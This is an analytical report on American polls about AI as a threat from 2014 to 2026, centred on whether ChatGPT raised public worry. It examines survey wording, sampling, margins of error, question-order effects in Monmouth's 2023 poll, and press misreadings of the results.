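# The first American polls on AI as a threat after ChatGPT, December 2022 to March 2023

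## What polls had found before ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. Over the next four months American pollsters asked what the public thinks of artificial intelligence (AI) and whether people see it as a danger, subjects they had polled only occasionally before. In 2015 Monmouth University in New Jersey had found that 44% of American adults worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023 it found that 55% did.

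The two Monmouth polls that suggest ChatGPT made Americans more afraid of AI were taken almost eight years apart. In between, other pollsters asked similar questions and got results ranging from 12% to 57%, depending on how they worded the question. The choice of earlier poll for comparison can therefore make fear of AI appear to have risen sharply, held steady or fallen slightly after ChatGPT.

The timing of each poll matters too. Newspapers usually date a poll by its publication, which can come weeks after the field dates, the days on which the pollster collected the answers. Four events help to place the polls of that winter and spring:

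- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft announces a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Within days reporters are publishing strange and hostile replies from it.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: the date on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which asks AI developers to pause work on anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months.

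Someone who answered Monmouth's questions in January could have heard of ChatGPT, but not of the Bing chatbot or the letter.

### How to read a poll

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. One is a probability sample, drawn at random from nearly the whole population, for example by dialling random telephone numbers; Monmouth University reached 1,005 adults by telephone in 2015. The other is an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers for online surveys, from which the pollster has to build a sample that resembles the country. The survey firm YouGov did this in 2018 for GovAI, a research group then at Oxford University. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people, matched them to census data on gender, age, race and education, kept 2,000, and weighted those partly by their vote in the 2016 presidential election. Matching cannot correct for traits it leaves out. In GovAI's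 sample, 735 of the 2,000 people reported experience of computer science or programming, which looks high for the general public, and they were keener on AI than the rest.

The margin of error is how far chance in drawing the sample could move a result. At the usual 95% confidence, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people polled. For a result near 50% among 1,004 people, it is 3.1 percentage points. The formula assumes a random sample. Pollsters also report a margin of error for opt-in panels, but it holds there only if the matched volunteers behave like a random sample.

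Weighting makes chance errors larger, and the design effect measures by how much. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, surveyed 1,535 adult internet users online in May 2018. People aged 18 to 24 made up 8.8% of respondents but 13.9% of the target population, so to correct for age, each of them has to count as about 1.6 people, and each respondent over 65 as about 0.8. The age figures alone imply a small design effect of roughly 1.06, which means the 1,535 interviews give as much information as about 1,450 unweighted ones. With a design effect of 2, 1,000 interviews give only as much information as 500, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 4.4.

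The questionnaire can change a poll's result more than the sample does. A trend question, which the same pollster repeats in the same words, avoids part of this problem. Monmouth asked one in 2015 and 2023. Earlier questions can still affect the answers to later ones, which is called an order effect. In October 2003, the Pew Research Center found 45% support for letting gay couples enter legal agreements with the rights of marriage when the question followed one about gay marriage, and 37% when it did not.

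A forced-choice question makes people pick one of two statements, with no middle option. *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for November 20, 2018* (Rasmussen, 2018) reported that 41% of voters worried that AI and automation would lead to mass unemployment, while 59% believed the technology would create new types of jobs. The two figures add up to 100%, so the result shows no undecided voters, though many very likely had no settled view.

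### Existential-threat questions from 2014 to 2019

An existential-threat question asks whether AI could end or endanger humanity's existence, rather than harm jobs or daily life. YouGov asked Americans one in December 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*, 27% thought AI probably would do so and 50% thought it probably would not.

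A little more than two years later, in spring 2017, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,200 US adults online about a much stronger claim, that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat; 50% agreed and 31% disagreed. The firm's published tables for registered voters, *National Tracking Poll #170401* (2017), give field dates of 30 March to 1 April and cover President Trump, health care and data privacy, but not AI. The AI results come from two secondary sources that give the same figures: Scherer's *Op-ed* (2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, and *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts.

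There are good reasons to doubt the 50% figure. *Response Order and Response Balance Effects Experiments* (Smith 2009) summarises research on "yea-saying", the tendency to agree with a statement that an interviewer offers. The word "greatest" should have lowered the number, since anyone who feared AI but feared nuclear war more should have disagreed, yet the result was well above YouGov's. Scherer also noted that 21% of respondents had seen, read or heard nothing at all about AI, and 27% not much. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI was safe and supported further research on it by 51% to about 31%, which is strange if half of them saw it as the greatest threat to their species. The questionnaire also raised the idea that machines may become smart enough to control humans, and if that item came first, it may have increased agreement.

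Brookings asked a plainer question in its survey of 9 to 11 May 2018, and published the full wording. Asked whether AI represents a "threat to human beings", 32% said it was a threat, 24% said it was not, and 44% did not know or did not answer. This is only loosely an existential-threat question, because "threat to human beings" can mean much less than extinction. It also followed items on jobs and privacy, where many people had said they expected losses, yet fewer than a third chose "threat". The 44% included the kind of people whom Morning Consult's wording had nudged towards agreeing.

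Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's survey for GovAI, from the same year, was the most careful of the group. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, then asked people to suppose that such machines could one day exist and to judge their overall long-run effect on humanity. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. Another 22% expected an outcome that was bad on balance, 21% a neutral one, 21% a good one and 5% an extremely good one, while 18% did not know. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 34% to 26%, but only about a third of the pessimists expected an extremely bad outcome.

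At the start of the survey, before any other question on AI, the same respondents each considered five risks from a list of 15 global risks. They judged how likely each was to happen within ten years and how bad it would be. A risk counted as global if it could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* places the harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less damaging risks, close to those of synthetic biology. Natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather all ranked far above them. The answers are useful mainly for ranking the risks. Taken literally, the averages implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within a decade, probably because people tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale.

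In 2017, half of Americans called AI the greatest existential threat, but in 2018 Americans ranked it near the bottom of a list of dangers. Zhang and Dafoe offer two possible explanations for their 2018 result. The average American may not have seen AI as a substantial global risk, or people may have worried about harm more than ten years away. The 12% who feared an extremely bad outcome lend the second explanation some support. Against it, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, although the harm might still come years after the machines. On either explanation, the 2017 figure looks mostly like a product of the question's wording, since few people who were shown a list of other dangers put AI at the top.

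The highest figure came from the last poll, in which the pollster Scott Rasmussen and the online survey firm HarrisX questioned 1,004 registered voters on 17 and 18 April 2019. A copy of Rasmussen's release, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019), reports that 57% considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race and 43% did not. The commentary site Hot Air quoted the same paragraphs that week. Of all voters, 16% called the threat very serious, which leaves 41% for "somewhat", and 10% saw no threat at all. As in Rasmussen's question on jobs, the two groups add up to 100%, which leaves no share for "don't know".

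| Poll | AI a threat | Not a threat | No opinion | Threat, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2014: AI would probably end humanity | 27% | 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Morning Consult, spring 2017, in Scherer's account: greatest existential threat | 50% | 31% | 19% | 62% |
| Brookings, May 2018: threat to human beings | 32% | 24% | 44% | 57% |
| GovAI, 2018: extremely bad outcome, possibly extinction | 12% | 69% (any other outcome) | 18% | 15% |
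| Rasmussen and HarrisX, April 2019: at least somewhat of a threat to the human race | 57% | 43% | none | 57% |

The last column explains much of the spread. Brookings found 32% and, less than a year later, Rasmussen found 57%. Without the people who gave no opinion, the Brookings figure is also 57%, so the 25-point gap can be explained without any change in public opinion. The exact match is partly luck, because undecided people who are forced to choose may not split like everyone else.

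The samples also differed. Brookings polled internet users, Rasmussen polled registered voters, and the others polled all adults. This probably explains much less of the variation in results than wording does. When Pew compared the online platform that Brookings used with its own telephone polls on 43 questions, the median difference was about three points. The differences between wordings in the table reach 20, 30 and 40 points.

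The share who chose the most alarmed answer varied less. It was 16% in Rasmussen's poll, 12% in GovAI's, and 16% in Monmouth University's 2015 poll, where that answer was "very worried". The questions differ too much to establish a trend, but the results suggest that a small, fairly steady group was seriously frightened, while the answers of a much larger group depended on the options pollsters offered.

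### The headlines of April 2019

Rasmussen noted in its release that the 57% was up three points since November 2018, and reporters focused on the increase. Palmer (2019), in *Most people now think artificial intelligence poses a threat*, wrote in the Daily Mail that the number of people who fear AI was "on the rise". KREM, a television station in Spokane, Washington, titled its story *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*. Hot Air wrote in the headline of *Poll* that a majority "now recognize the threat", which assumes that the threat is real.

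A three-point rise was too small to support any of this. If the November sample was about as large as the April one, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 4.3 points, which is wider than for either poll alone because chance can affect both results. The true change could have been zero or a small fall.

Palmer also misread the 16% who saw a very serious threat as 16% of the 57%, which would make them 9% of voters, and KREM's wording could lead readers to the same mistake. The coverage therefore exaggerated the trend and, at least in the Daily Mail, understated the size of the one group that was plainly alarmed. Nearly four years before Monmouth's 2023 result, news outlets were already reporting that a majority feared AI and that the fear was growing.

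After that, pollsters mostly asked about other things. Morning Consult came close to asking about an existential threat in September 2021, when it surveyed 2,200 adults online for the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. According to AI Impacts' list of polls, 67% were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, and 51% thought it likely that humans would be unable to control it. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Despite Concerns that Artificial Intelligence Is a Threat to Democracy* (2021) reports that 48% felt the positives of more AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives, while 29% felt the opposite. Losing control of AI is not quite the same as human extinction, and AI Impacts' list, which omits Rasmussen's polls, has no existential-threat question between GovAI's in 2018 and Monmouth's in January 2023.

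## The Monmouth University poll of January 2023

The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 805 American adults from 26 to 30 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It asked about AI in the second half of a long interview about politics and published the answers on 15 February in *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023).

For the existential-threat question, interviewers asked how worried people were that "machines with artificial intelligence" could eventually pose "a threat to the existence of ...", and offered four answers. Monmouth had asked 1,005 adults the same question between 30 March and 2 April 2015. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports those results, which serve as the baseline.

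| Answer | 2015 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% | +9 |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% | +2 |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% | −11 |
| Don't know | 1% | 0% | −1 |

The first two rows add up to 44% in 2015 and 55% in 2023. Nearly all the change is at the two ends of the scale. This could have happened even if few people went from no worry to great worry, since the totals would be the same if many people each moved up one step.

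Interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, and almost nobody did. The 55% therefore probably includes people who would have ticked "not sure" in an online poll. This makes the figure hard to compare with Brookings's 32%, but it does not affect the comparison with 2015, when Monmouth treated "don't know" the same way.

### Testing the 11-point rise

Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023 and 3.1 points for 2015. Since the two polls are independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is √(5.7² + 3.1²) = 6.5 points. The rise of 11 points is well above that.

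This calculation is too generous, because only the 2023 margin includes the design effect. The Monmouth University Polling Institute labels the 2015 margin "unadjusted for sample design", so the 2015 poll was less precise than its stated margin suggests.

With no design effect, the 2023 poll's 805 interviews would have a margin of error of 3.5 points. The actual margin is about 1.65 times as large, which implies a design effect of 1.65², or 2.7, so the interviews carry about as much information as 300 unweighted ones. Much of the design effect comes from who answered the telephone. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *State of the Union Weakens* (2023), which reports other questions from the same interviews, lists 448 people with a four-year degree. They made up 56% of respondents, and Monmouth weighted them down to 33%.

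If the 2015 poll had the same design effect, its margin was 3.1 × 1.65 = 5.1 points. The margin on the difference is then √(5.7² + 5.1²) = 7.6 points, which is still smaller than the 11-point rise. The true rise was probably between 3 and 19 points.

The 2015 design effect is a guess, and design effects can vary a good deal between polls of the same size. In December 2022 the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2022) also interviewed 805 adults, and its margin of error of 5.0 points implies a design effect of 2.1. But the 2015 design effect would have to exceed 9 for chance to account for the whole rise.

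If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in 200. But Monmouth repeated nine questions about attitudes to AI, and the probability of at least one such gap among nine comparisons is about 4%. The rise is probably real, though the evidence is weaker than it would be if Monmouth had repeated only one question.

The evidence that worry had risen is stronger than the evidence that most Americans were now worried, because with a margin of error of 5.7 points, a result of 55% is compatible with a true figure just below half.

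### What stayed the same

Answers to most of the other repeated questions barely changed. In 2023, 41% expected computers with AI to do society more harm than good if scientists could develop them, compared with 42% in 2015. Machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy in the view of 73%, compared with 72% in 2015, and 56% thought such machines would hurt quality of life, compared with 54%.

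Monmouth took the harm-or-good question from a 1987 survey by the polling firm Cambridge Reports. In that survey, 20% expected more good than harm, 39% more harm than good, and 29% equal amounts of each. Monmouth concluded that Americans had become more pessimistic since 1987.

That is only half right. The 1987 figures add up to 88%, so about 12% gave no clear answer, compared with 3% or 4% in Monmouth's polls. Among people who chose one of the three answers, the share expecting more harm barely changed, from 44% in 1987 and 2015 to 43% in 2023. The share expecting more good fell from 23% to 11% and then to 9%, while the share answering "equal amounts" grew. Most of that shift had happened by 2015, long before ChatGPT.

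Monmouth also asked in both years whether five uses of AI were good or bad ideas. Opinion on robotic nurses, coal-mining machines and nuclear safety systems moved by three points or less, and support for self-driving delivery trucks rose from 29% to 35%. But opposition to armed drones that choose which buildings to attack rose from 54% to 63%, a change just outside the margin of error. This was one of two questions on which opinion clearly became more negative, and both were about machines that might kill people.

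### Who became more worried

Worry rose in every age group, and by most among people over 35.

| Age | Worried, 2015 | Worried, 2023 | Change in points | Margin of error, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 42% | 46% | +4 | ±13.8 |
| 35–54 | 43% | 55% | +12 | ±10.0 |
| 55 and over | 49% | 61% | +12 | ±8.1 |

The last column is a reason for caution. Only 138 of the 805 respondents were under 35, and a four-point rise in that group means little with a margin of error of almost 14 points. The 12-point rises among older people are at the edge of what chance could produce, allowing for error in the 2015 figures too. The poll also can't establish that older people changed more than younger ones, because the eight-point difference between their rises has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

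Monmouth's release says that concern "decreases with age", but its figures show concern rising with age, from 46% in the youngest group to 55% in the middle one and 61% in the oldest. The mistake apparently came from reading the release's list, which starts with the oldest group, as if it started with the youngest. In YouGov's polling that spring, however, concern did fall with age.

Older people worried more in both polls, and people aged 55 and over grew from 32% of the weighted sample in 2015 to 39% in 2023. If each age group had worried at its 2015 rate, this shift would have raised the total by only half a point.

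News about AI is a more obvious possible explanation. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%, and among those under 35 it rose from 12% to 45%. But people who had heard a lot were about as worried as those who had heard less. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. In 2023, Monmouth again found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little or nothing.

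The same calculation as for age shows that increased attention explains little of the rise in worry. If each of the three groups had kept its 2015 level of worry while the public's attention rose to its 2023 level, total worry would have been 43%, slightly lower than in 2015. Worry must have risen both among people who paid close attention and among people who did not.

Education mattered far more in 2015, when 54% of people with a high-school education or less were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. People who relied heavily on technology were also less worried than others. Heavy reliance became more common over the next eight years, which should have reduced worry a little.

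### Did ChatGPT cause the rise?

The timing makes ChatGPT an attractive explanation. Sixty per cent of respondents had heard of products like it less than nine weeks after its release.

ChatGPT could plausibly have raised worry about extinction without changing the answers on harm, jobs or quality of life. For those three questions, respondents had to suppose that thinking machines exist and judge their effects. The existential-threat question measured how worried respondents were, which depends partly on whether they expect such machines to arrive. Seeing a program write fluent essays could make people think that thinking machines are much more likely without changing their opinions of the effects.

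The findings on attention count against the idea that ChatGPT caused the rise in worry. If it had caused the whole rise and had affected only the 60% who had heard of it, worry in that group would have had to rise by about 18 points. People who followed AI news closely were presumably the most likely to know of ChatGPT, so they should have been noticeably more worried than the rest, but they were not. Young people should also have stood out, since their attention to AI had grown most. ChatGPT may still have changed the general mood, including among people who could not have named it, but Monmouth's questions could not have detected such an effect.

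The two polls were almost eight years apart, so worry could have risen at any time after April 2015. Rasmussen and HarrisX had already found a majority who saw AI as a threat in 2019, though they asked a different question. Monmouth also changed how it reached people. Landlines accounted for 703 of the 1,005 interviews in 2015, or 70%, and for 281 of the 805 in 2023, or 35%. Another 84 people in 2023 had taken part in earlier Monmouth polls. Weighting by age, education, region, race and gender removes some of the resulting differences, but nobody knows whether the rest would push the measured level of worry up or down.

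Changes to the questionnaire are a more serious problem. In both years interviewers defined AI, then asked about its harms and benefits, its effects on jobs and quality of life, the list of uses, and finally the threat to humanity. In 2023 they added five questions. Four came before the list of uses: whether people had heard of ChatGPT, whether AI would one day write entire news articles, whether that would be good or bad, and how likely students were to cheat with it. Immediately before the question about the threat to humanity, interviewers also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices.

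Answers to the three questions asked before all this new material changed by two points or less, while answers to the question asked after it changed by 11 points. An order effect would produce this pattern.

The questions on ChatGPT and cheating probably did not cause the rise in Monmouth's results, since most of the uses that people judged right after them became no less popular. The question about the regulator is a more likely cause. Comparing AI to drugs implies that it is dangerous enough to need official approval, and people heard that comparison just before saying how worried they were. In Pew's 2003 experiment, one preceding question changed the answers by eight points. An effect of that size would account for most of Monmouth's rise. Monmouth could not measure the effect because it did not ask half the sample the existential-threat question first.

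Earlier parts of the interview probably mattered less. Interviewers asked several times whether classified documents in politicians' homes could pose "a threat to national security" (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2023). These questions might have made people more fearful, but they also came before the harm-or-good question, and the answers to that did not change.

Of those polled, 55% favoured the regulator and 41% opposed it. Support was highest among adults under 35, at 76%, compared with just under half of older adults. Adults under 35 were also the least worried about extinction, which suggests that most supporters had other harms in mind. Support also differed widely by party, with 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans in favour.

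Worry about AI as a threat to humanity was probably higher in January 2023 than in 2015, though the order of the questions may have exaggerated the increase. ChatGPT may have contributed, but nothing in the poll links it to the increase.

Monmouth seems never to have run a third poll with the 2015 questionnaire, though one would have helped. A partial list of the Monmouth University Polling Institute's later releases has no title about AI, although a release on another subject could include a question about it. The institute can no longer run a third poll because the university closed it on 1 July 2025. The university's president, Leahy (2025), wrote in *Important Update on the Monmouth University Polling Institute* that public polling no longer fitted the university's strategy and had become harder and more expensive. The institute's founding director, Patrick Murray, did not leave by choice,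 according to New Jersey Globe's *Monmouth University will shutter its gold standard polling institute*.

In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) drew on the Monmouth poll for an online survey of 2,444 adults, with questions on an FDA-like regulator, worry about AI, and whether AI would do more harm or good. Its results cannot extend Monmouth's trend because the pollster and method were different.

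### How the press reported the poll

Monmouth did little to publicize the result on extinction. The title of its release mentioned only "concerns", and the subtitle was about students using ChatGPT to cheat. The opening paragraph described opinion on AI's impact as "largely unchanged, with a few exceptions", and the 55% figure appeared five paragraphs later. In 2015, when most people were not worried, Monmouth had opened its release by asking whether AI was "the wave of the future or the end of human civilization".

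The American coverage followed Monmouth's emphasis. The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing* (2023) led with a finding about journalism and mentioned the threat to human existence in its sixth paragraph, where it gave the 55% and 44% figures correctly. It incorrectly reported that 35% had heard about recent developments in AI. That was the share who had heard a lot, and another 52% had heard a little. New Jersey Business Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* reprinted the release, including the mistaken sentence about age.

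The South Korean outlet Asia Economy changed the meaning of the result in a headline. The headline of Kwak's report, *Only 1 in 10 Americans Say "AI Will Be Beneficial"*, continued with the claim that 55% believed AI would eventually threaten humanity. The article itself correctly described a concern that AI could do so. The difference is large because people can be somewhat worried about something they consider unlikely. When YouGov asked in 2014 whether AI probably would end the human race, only 27% said yes.

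Stein-Perlman (2023) responded the day after the release with *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, published at AI Impacts. Stein-Perlman called the survey high-quality and made a similar slip, writing that 55% "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat". The post concluded that Americans already worried about AI safety and would support regulation, so the main difficulty was helping the people in charge to act well, "not making people care enough about AI to act at all".

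In the Monmouth poll, a quarter of adults were very worried about AI and 30% were only somewhat worried. No question measured how much AI mattered to them compared with inflation, crime or health care. In GovAI's 2018 survey, where people judged AI alongside other dangers, it ranked near the bottom.

In a more persuasive footnote to the post, Stein-Perlman noted that Monmouth's respondents were generally more negative about AI than those in other surveys, and offered two possible reasons. Public opinion might have recently become more negative, or Monmouth's definition of AI, which included the phrase "computers being able to think for themselves", might be "relatively scary". Monmouth's 2015 results favour the second explanation. Interviewers read out the same definition that year, and about the same share of people expected more harm than good, years before ChatGPT existed.

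## Pew and YouGov polls on ChatGPT and AI in daily life

Most pollsters that winter asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT, how they felt about AI in daily life, and what it would do to jobs, rather than asking about human survival. The answers don't measure how many people feared extinction, since someone can be concerned about AI for many other reasons. But Pew and YouGov repeated some of their questions within months, so their polls can date a change in opinion far more precisely than Monmouth's can.

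### Pew's question on concern and excitement

Pew surveyed 11,004 adults online from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They were a probability sample, recruited through random samples of home addresses and telephone numbers, and Pew gave a tablet to anyone without internet access at home. Refusals and dropouts left a cumulative response rate of 4%. The margin of error was 1.4 percentage points.

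Pew Research Center's questionnaire began with a short description of AI as technology that learns to do ordinary human tasks, such as recognising speech, which is much tamer than Monmouth's phrase about computers thinking for themselves. Pew then asked how much people had heard about AI, and whether its increased use in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reported little change since November 2021. The full series comes from Pew Research Center (2026).

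| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The whole rise came in the seven and a half months between the second poll and the third. It was 14 points, and the margin of error on the difference is 2.0 points if the August 2023 poll, with 11,201 respondents, had the same margin as the December one. The topline from Pew Research Center (2023) shows the same wording and the same preceding question in both polls, so neither can explain the rise. The comparison with 2021 is less exact because the question that year was about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

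Pew's polls are better evidence than Monmouth's that opinion changed after ChatGPT's release, but they do not confirm that it had already changed when Monmouth telephoned people in late January. The Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and the open letter all came between Monmouth's interviews and Pew's August poll, and Pew did not ask the question during that time.

Concern also grew among people who had heard a lot about AI. In December 2022, 31% of them were more concerned than excited and 23% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. By August 2023, those shares were 47% and 15%. Among people who had heard a little, the share who were more concerned than excited rose 19 points to 58%.

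The group who had heard a lot about AI grew from 26% to 33% of the public, but worried newcomers cannot explain all of the rise in concern within it. If nobody had left the group, everyone already in it had kept the same opinion, and every newcomer had been mostly concerned, the share who were mostly concerned would have reached only (0.31 × 26 + 7)/33 = 46%. Greater attention to AI does not explain the rise among the whole public either. In December, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little, so growth in their numbers should have lowered the overall share slightly.

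Concern rose by similar amounts at every age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives increases between December 2022 and August 2023 of 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. Pew's large samples make these figures more reliable than Monmouth's, which had suggested a much smaller rise among the young. Overall concern has held steady since 2023, but by June 2026 concern had risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

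Pew's question measures whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, not how strongly they feel either. The share who were at least as concerned as excited rose from 84% in December 2022 to 88% in August 2023. The share who felt both equally changed more, falling by ten points.

The question also does not record what people were concerned about. Someone worried about their data and someone worried about extinction would both count as more concerned than excited. In August 2023 Pew also asked whether AI was doing more to help or to hurt in eight areas. More people answered "help" than "hurt" in five of them, including medical care and finding accurate information online, but for keeping personal information private, 53% answered "hurt" and 10% "help".

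### How many people had heard of ChatGPT

YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 24 and 27 January 2023, almost the same days as Monmouth's poll. In YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023), 13% had heard a lot about ChatGPT, 34% a little and 54% nothing at all, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. YouGov's article on the poll reports that 46%, after rounding, had heard of ChatGPT and 6% had used it.

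Monmouth's figure for awareness was 60%, 14 points higher than YouGov's. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about twice the margin of error on the difference. The two polls also asked different questions. In the Monmouth University Poll (2023), interviewers asked people whether they had heard about "A.I. products – such as ChatGPT" that hold conversations and write essays, so anyone who had heard of any such product could truthfully answer yes. The question came after five others about AI, and some people may have been reluctant to admit to an interviewer that they had not heard of something. YouGov's respondents answered on a screen, were asked only about ChatGPT, and could choose "nothing at all".

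Polls in March suggest that 60% was too high for ChatGPT itself. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 58% of adults had heard of it and 14% had used it, based on a survey of 10,701 adults between 13 and 19 March. If 60% had been right in January, awareness would not have grown in the weeks when Microsoft announced its chatbot and OpenAI released GPT-4. The think tank Data for Progress found even less awareness in March. Kacholia's *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* reports that 55% of voters had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT.

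The lower figure makes it harder to attribute all of Monmouth's 11-point rise in worry about extinction to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT affected only the 46% who had heard of it, worry among them would have had to rise by 24 points, rather than the 18 implied by Monmouth's own figure for awareness.

### Opinion of AI-written text

In the same January poll, 36% thought advances in AI-based text generation would be bad for society and 13% thought they would be good. Another 23% answered "neither" and 28% were not sure. Among people aged 65 and over, 48% answered "bad", compared with 27% of adults under 30.

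YouGov repeated the question for The Economist from 20 to 23 May, with 1,500 adult citizens. This time 34% answered "bad" and 19% "good". The two-point fall could easily be chance, but the six-point rise is larger than the margin of error on that difference, about three and a half points.

Nearly all of the rise came from people who used AI tools at least somewhat often. They made up about a quarter of adults in both months, but the share of them who answered "good" rose from 30% to 52%, which alone added about six points to the total. This does not show that using AI improved people's opinion of it, since enthusiasts may have started using it while disappointed users stopped.

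Approval of text generators therefore grew a little while concern about AI, as Pew measured it, was rising or about to rise. People may have been thinking of other uses of AI when they answered Pew. Most of the increase Pew found may also have come before late January or after late May.

### YouGov's technology polls, before and after ChatGPT

In April 2022 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about 16 emerging technologies, and a year later it asked another 1,000 about the same list. ChatGPT came out between the two polls. The figures below come from YouGov's published tables for 2022 and 2023 and from its article on a similar poll in 2024.

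| Answer | April 2022 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard a lot about AI | 27% | 41% | 46% |
| AI likely to become widespread* | 69% | 77% | 82% |
| AI would be good for society* | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| AI would be bad for society* | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Computers already more intelligent than people | 15% | 27%† | 30%† |

\* Among people who had heard of AI. † Different question from 2022.

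The fall from 43% to 37% slightly exceeds the margin of error on the difference, about five points, but the rise from 30% to 33% does not. Taken alone, these changes would be weak evidence that opinion of AI had worsened, but the results for the other 15 technologies strengthen it. On the same question, 12 of them gained support, two did not move, and artificial organs lost one point. Virtual reality rose from 43% to 46% and quantum computing from 59% to 66%. If the 2023 sample had been more pessimistic in general, support for other technologies would have fallen as well, but only AI's fell by more than one point.

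Before ChatGPT, YouGov had ranked AI the second most promising of the 16 technologies, behind 3D printing. YouGov scored each technology by averaging the shares of people who thought it would spread, would be good for society and deserved government investment, then multiplying that average by the share who had heard of it. By that formula, AI's score would have risen from about 49 to 52 in 2023, because more people had heard of AI and expected it to spread, even though fewer thought it would be good for society.

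The apparent jump in the share who thought computers were already more intelligent than people is much less reliable. In 2022 YouGov asked how likely it was that computers would eventually become more intelligent, and "already" came fifth in the published list of answers, after four degrees of likelihood. In 2023 it asked "by when, if ever" this would happen, and "already" came first, followed by dates. Some people who chose "very likely" in 2022 might well have chosen "already" under the new wording.

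In 2022, a combined 62% thought computers already were or probably would become more intelligent. In 2023, a combined 66% thought this had happened or ever would. The change was small, and the two questions differed. YouGov's 2024 article reported that the "already" share had doubled since 2022, without mentioning the new question. Between 2023 and 2024, that share rose three points.

### Jobs, and a joke about the end of the world

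The polling firm Change Research came closer to the subject of extinction, though only through a joke that AI would probably end the world, but there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Of the 1,326 voters it surveyed, 54% said they would think badly of someone who said something like this. *Artificial Intelligence Survey Results* (Clermont, 2023), a memo dated 9 March, summarises the answers but doesn't give field dates or a margin of error.

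The memo used the result to advise AI's creators and supporters on how to talk about their products. The result is poor evidence of fear, because a voter who thought the danger absurd could dislike the joke as much as one who took it seriously, and a frightened voter might even approve of someone willing to mention the risk.

Change Research asked ChatGPT to summarise concerns about AI, and 85% of voters polled agreed with the summary. It mentioned lost jobs, bias and the need for regulation, but not extinction. Because it also said that AI should benefit everyone, it is hard to know which part voters had in mind when they agreed.

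Views on jobs followed a clearer pattern, with people expecting AI to harm employment in general but not their own. In the Change Research survey, 60% thought it would hurt the availability of good jobs in their area, while 22% believed they could lose their own job to it. Marist, the polling institute of Marist College in New York State, interviewed 1,327 adults from 20 to 23 March. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 55% expected businesses to use programs like ChatGPT to replace people, while 39% expected the programs to make people more productive. Yet 75% of workers did not think AI would be doing their job within ten years.

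The alternatives offered in a question also affect the answers. When Marist asked respondents to choose between students using such programs to learn and using them to cheat, they split 46% to 46%. Monmouth had asked only about cheating, and 89% thought it at least somewhat likely. The two results are compatible, since people may expect students to do both.

### How the press reported the Pew polls

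Pew published the results of its December survey on 15 February 2023, the same day as Monmouth's release and eight days after Microsoft announced the Bing chatbot. A reader who did not know the field dates could easily have thought the results showed the public's reaction to that announcement.

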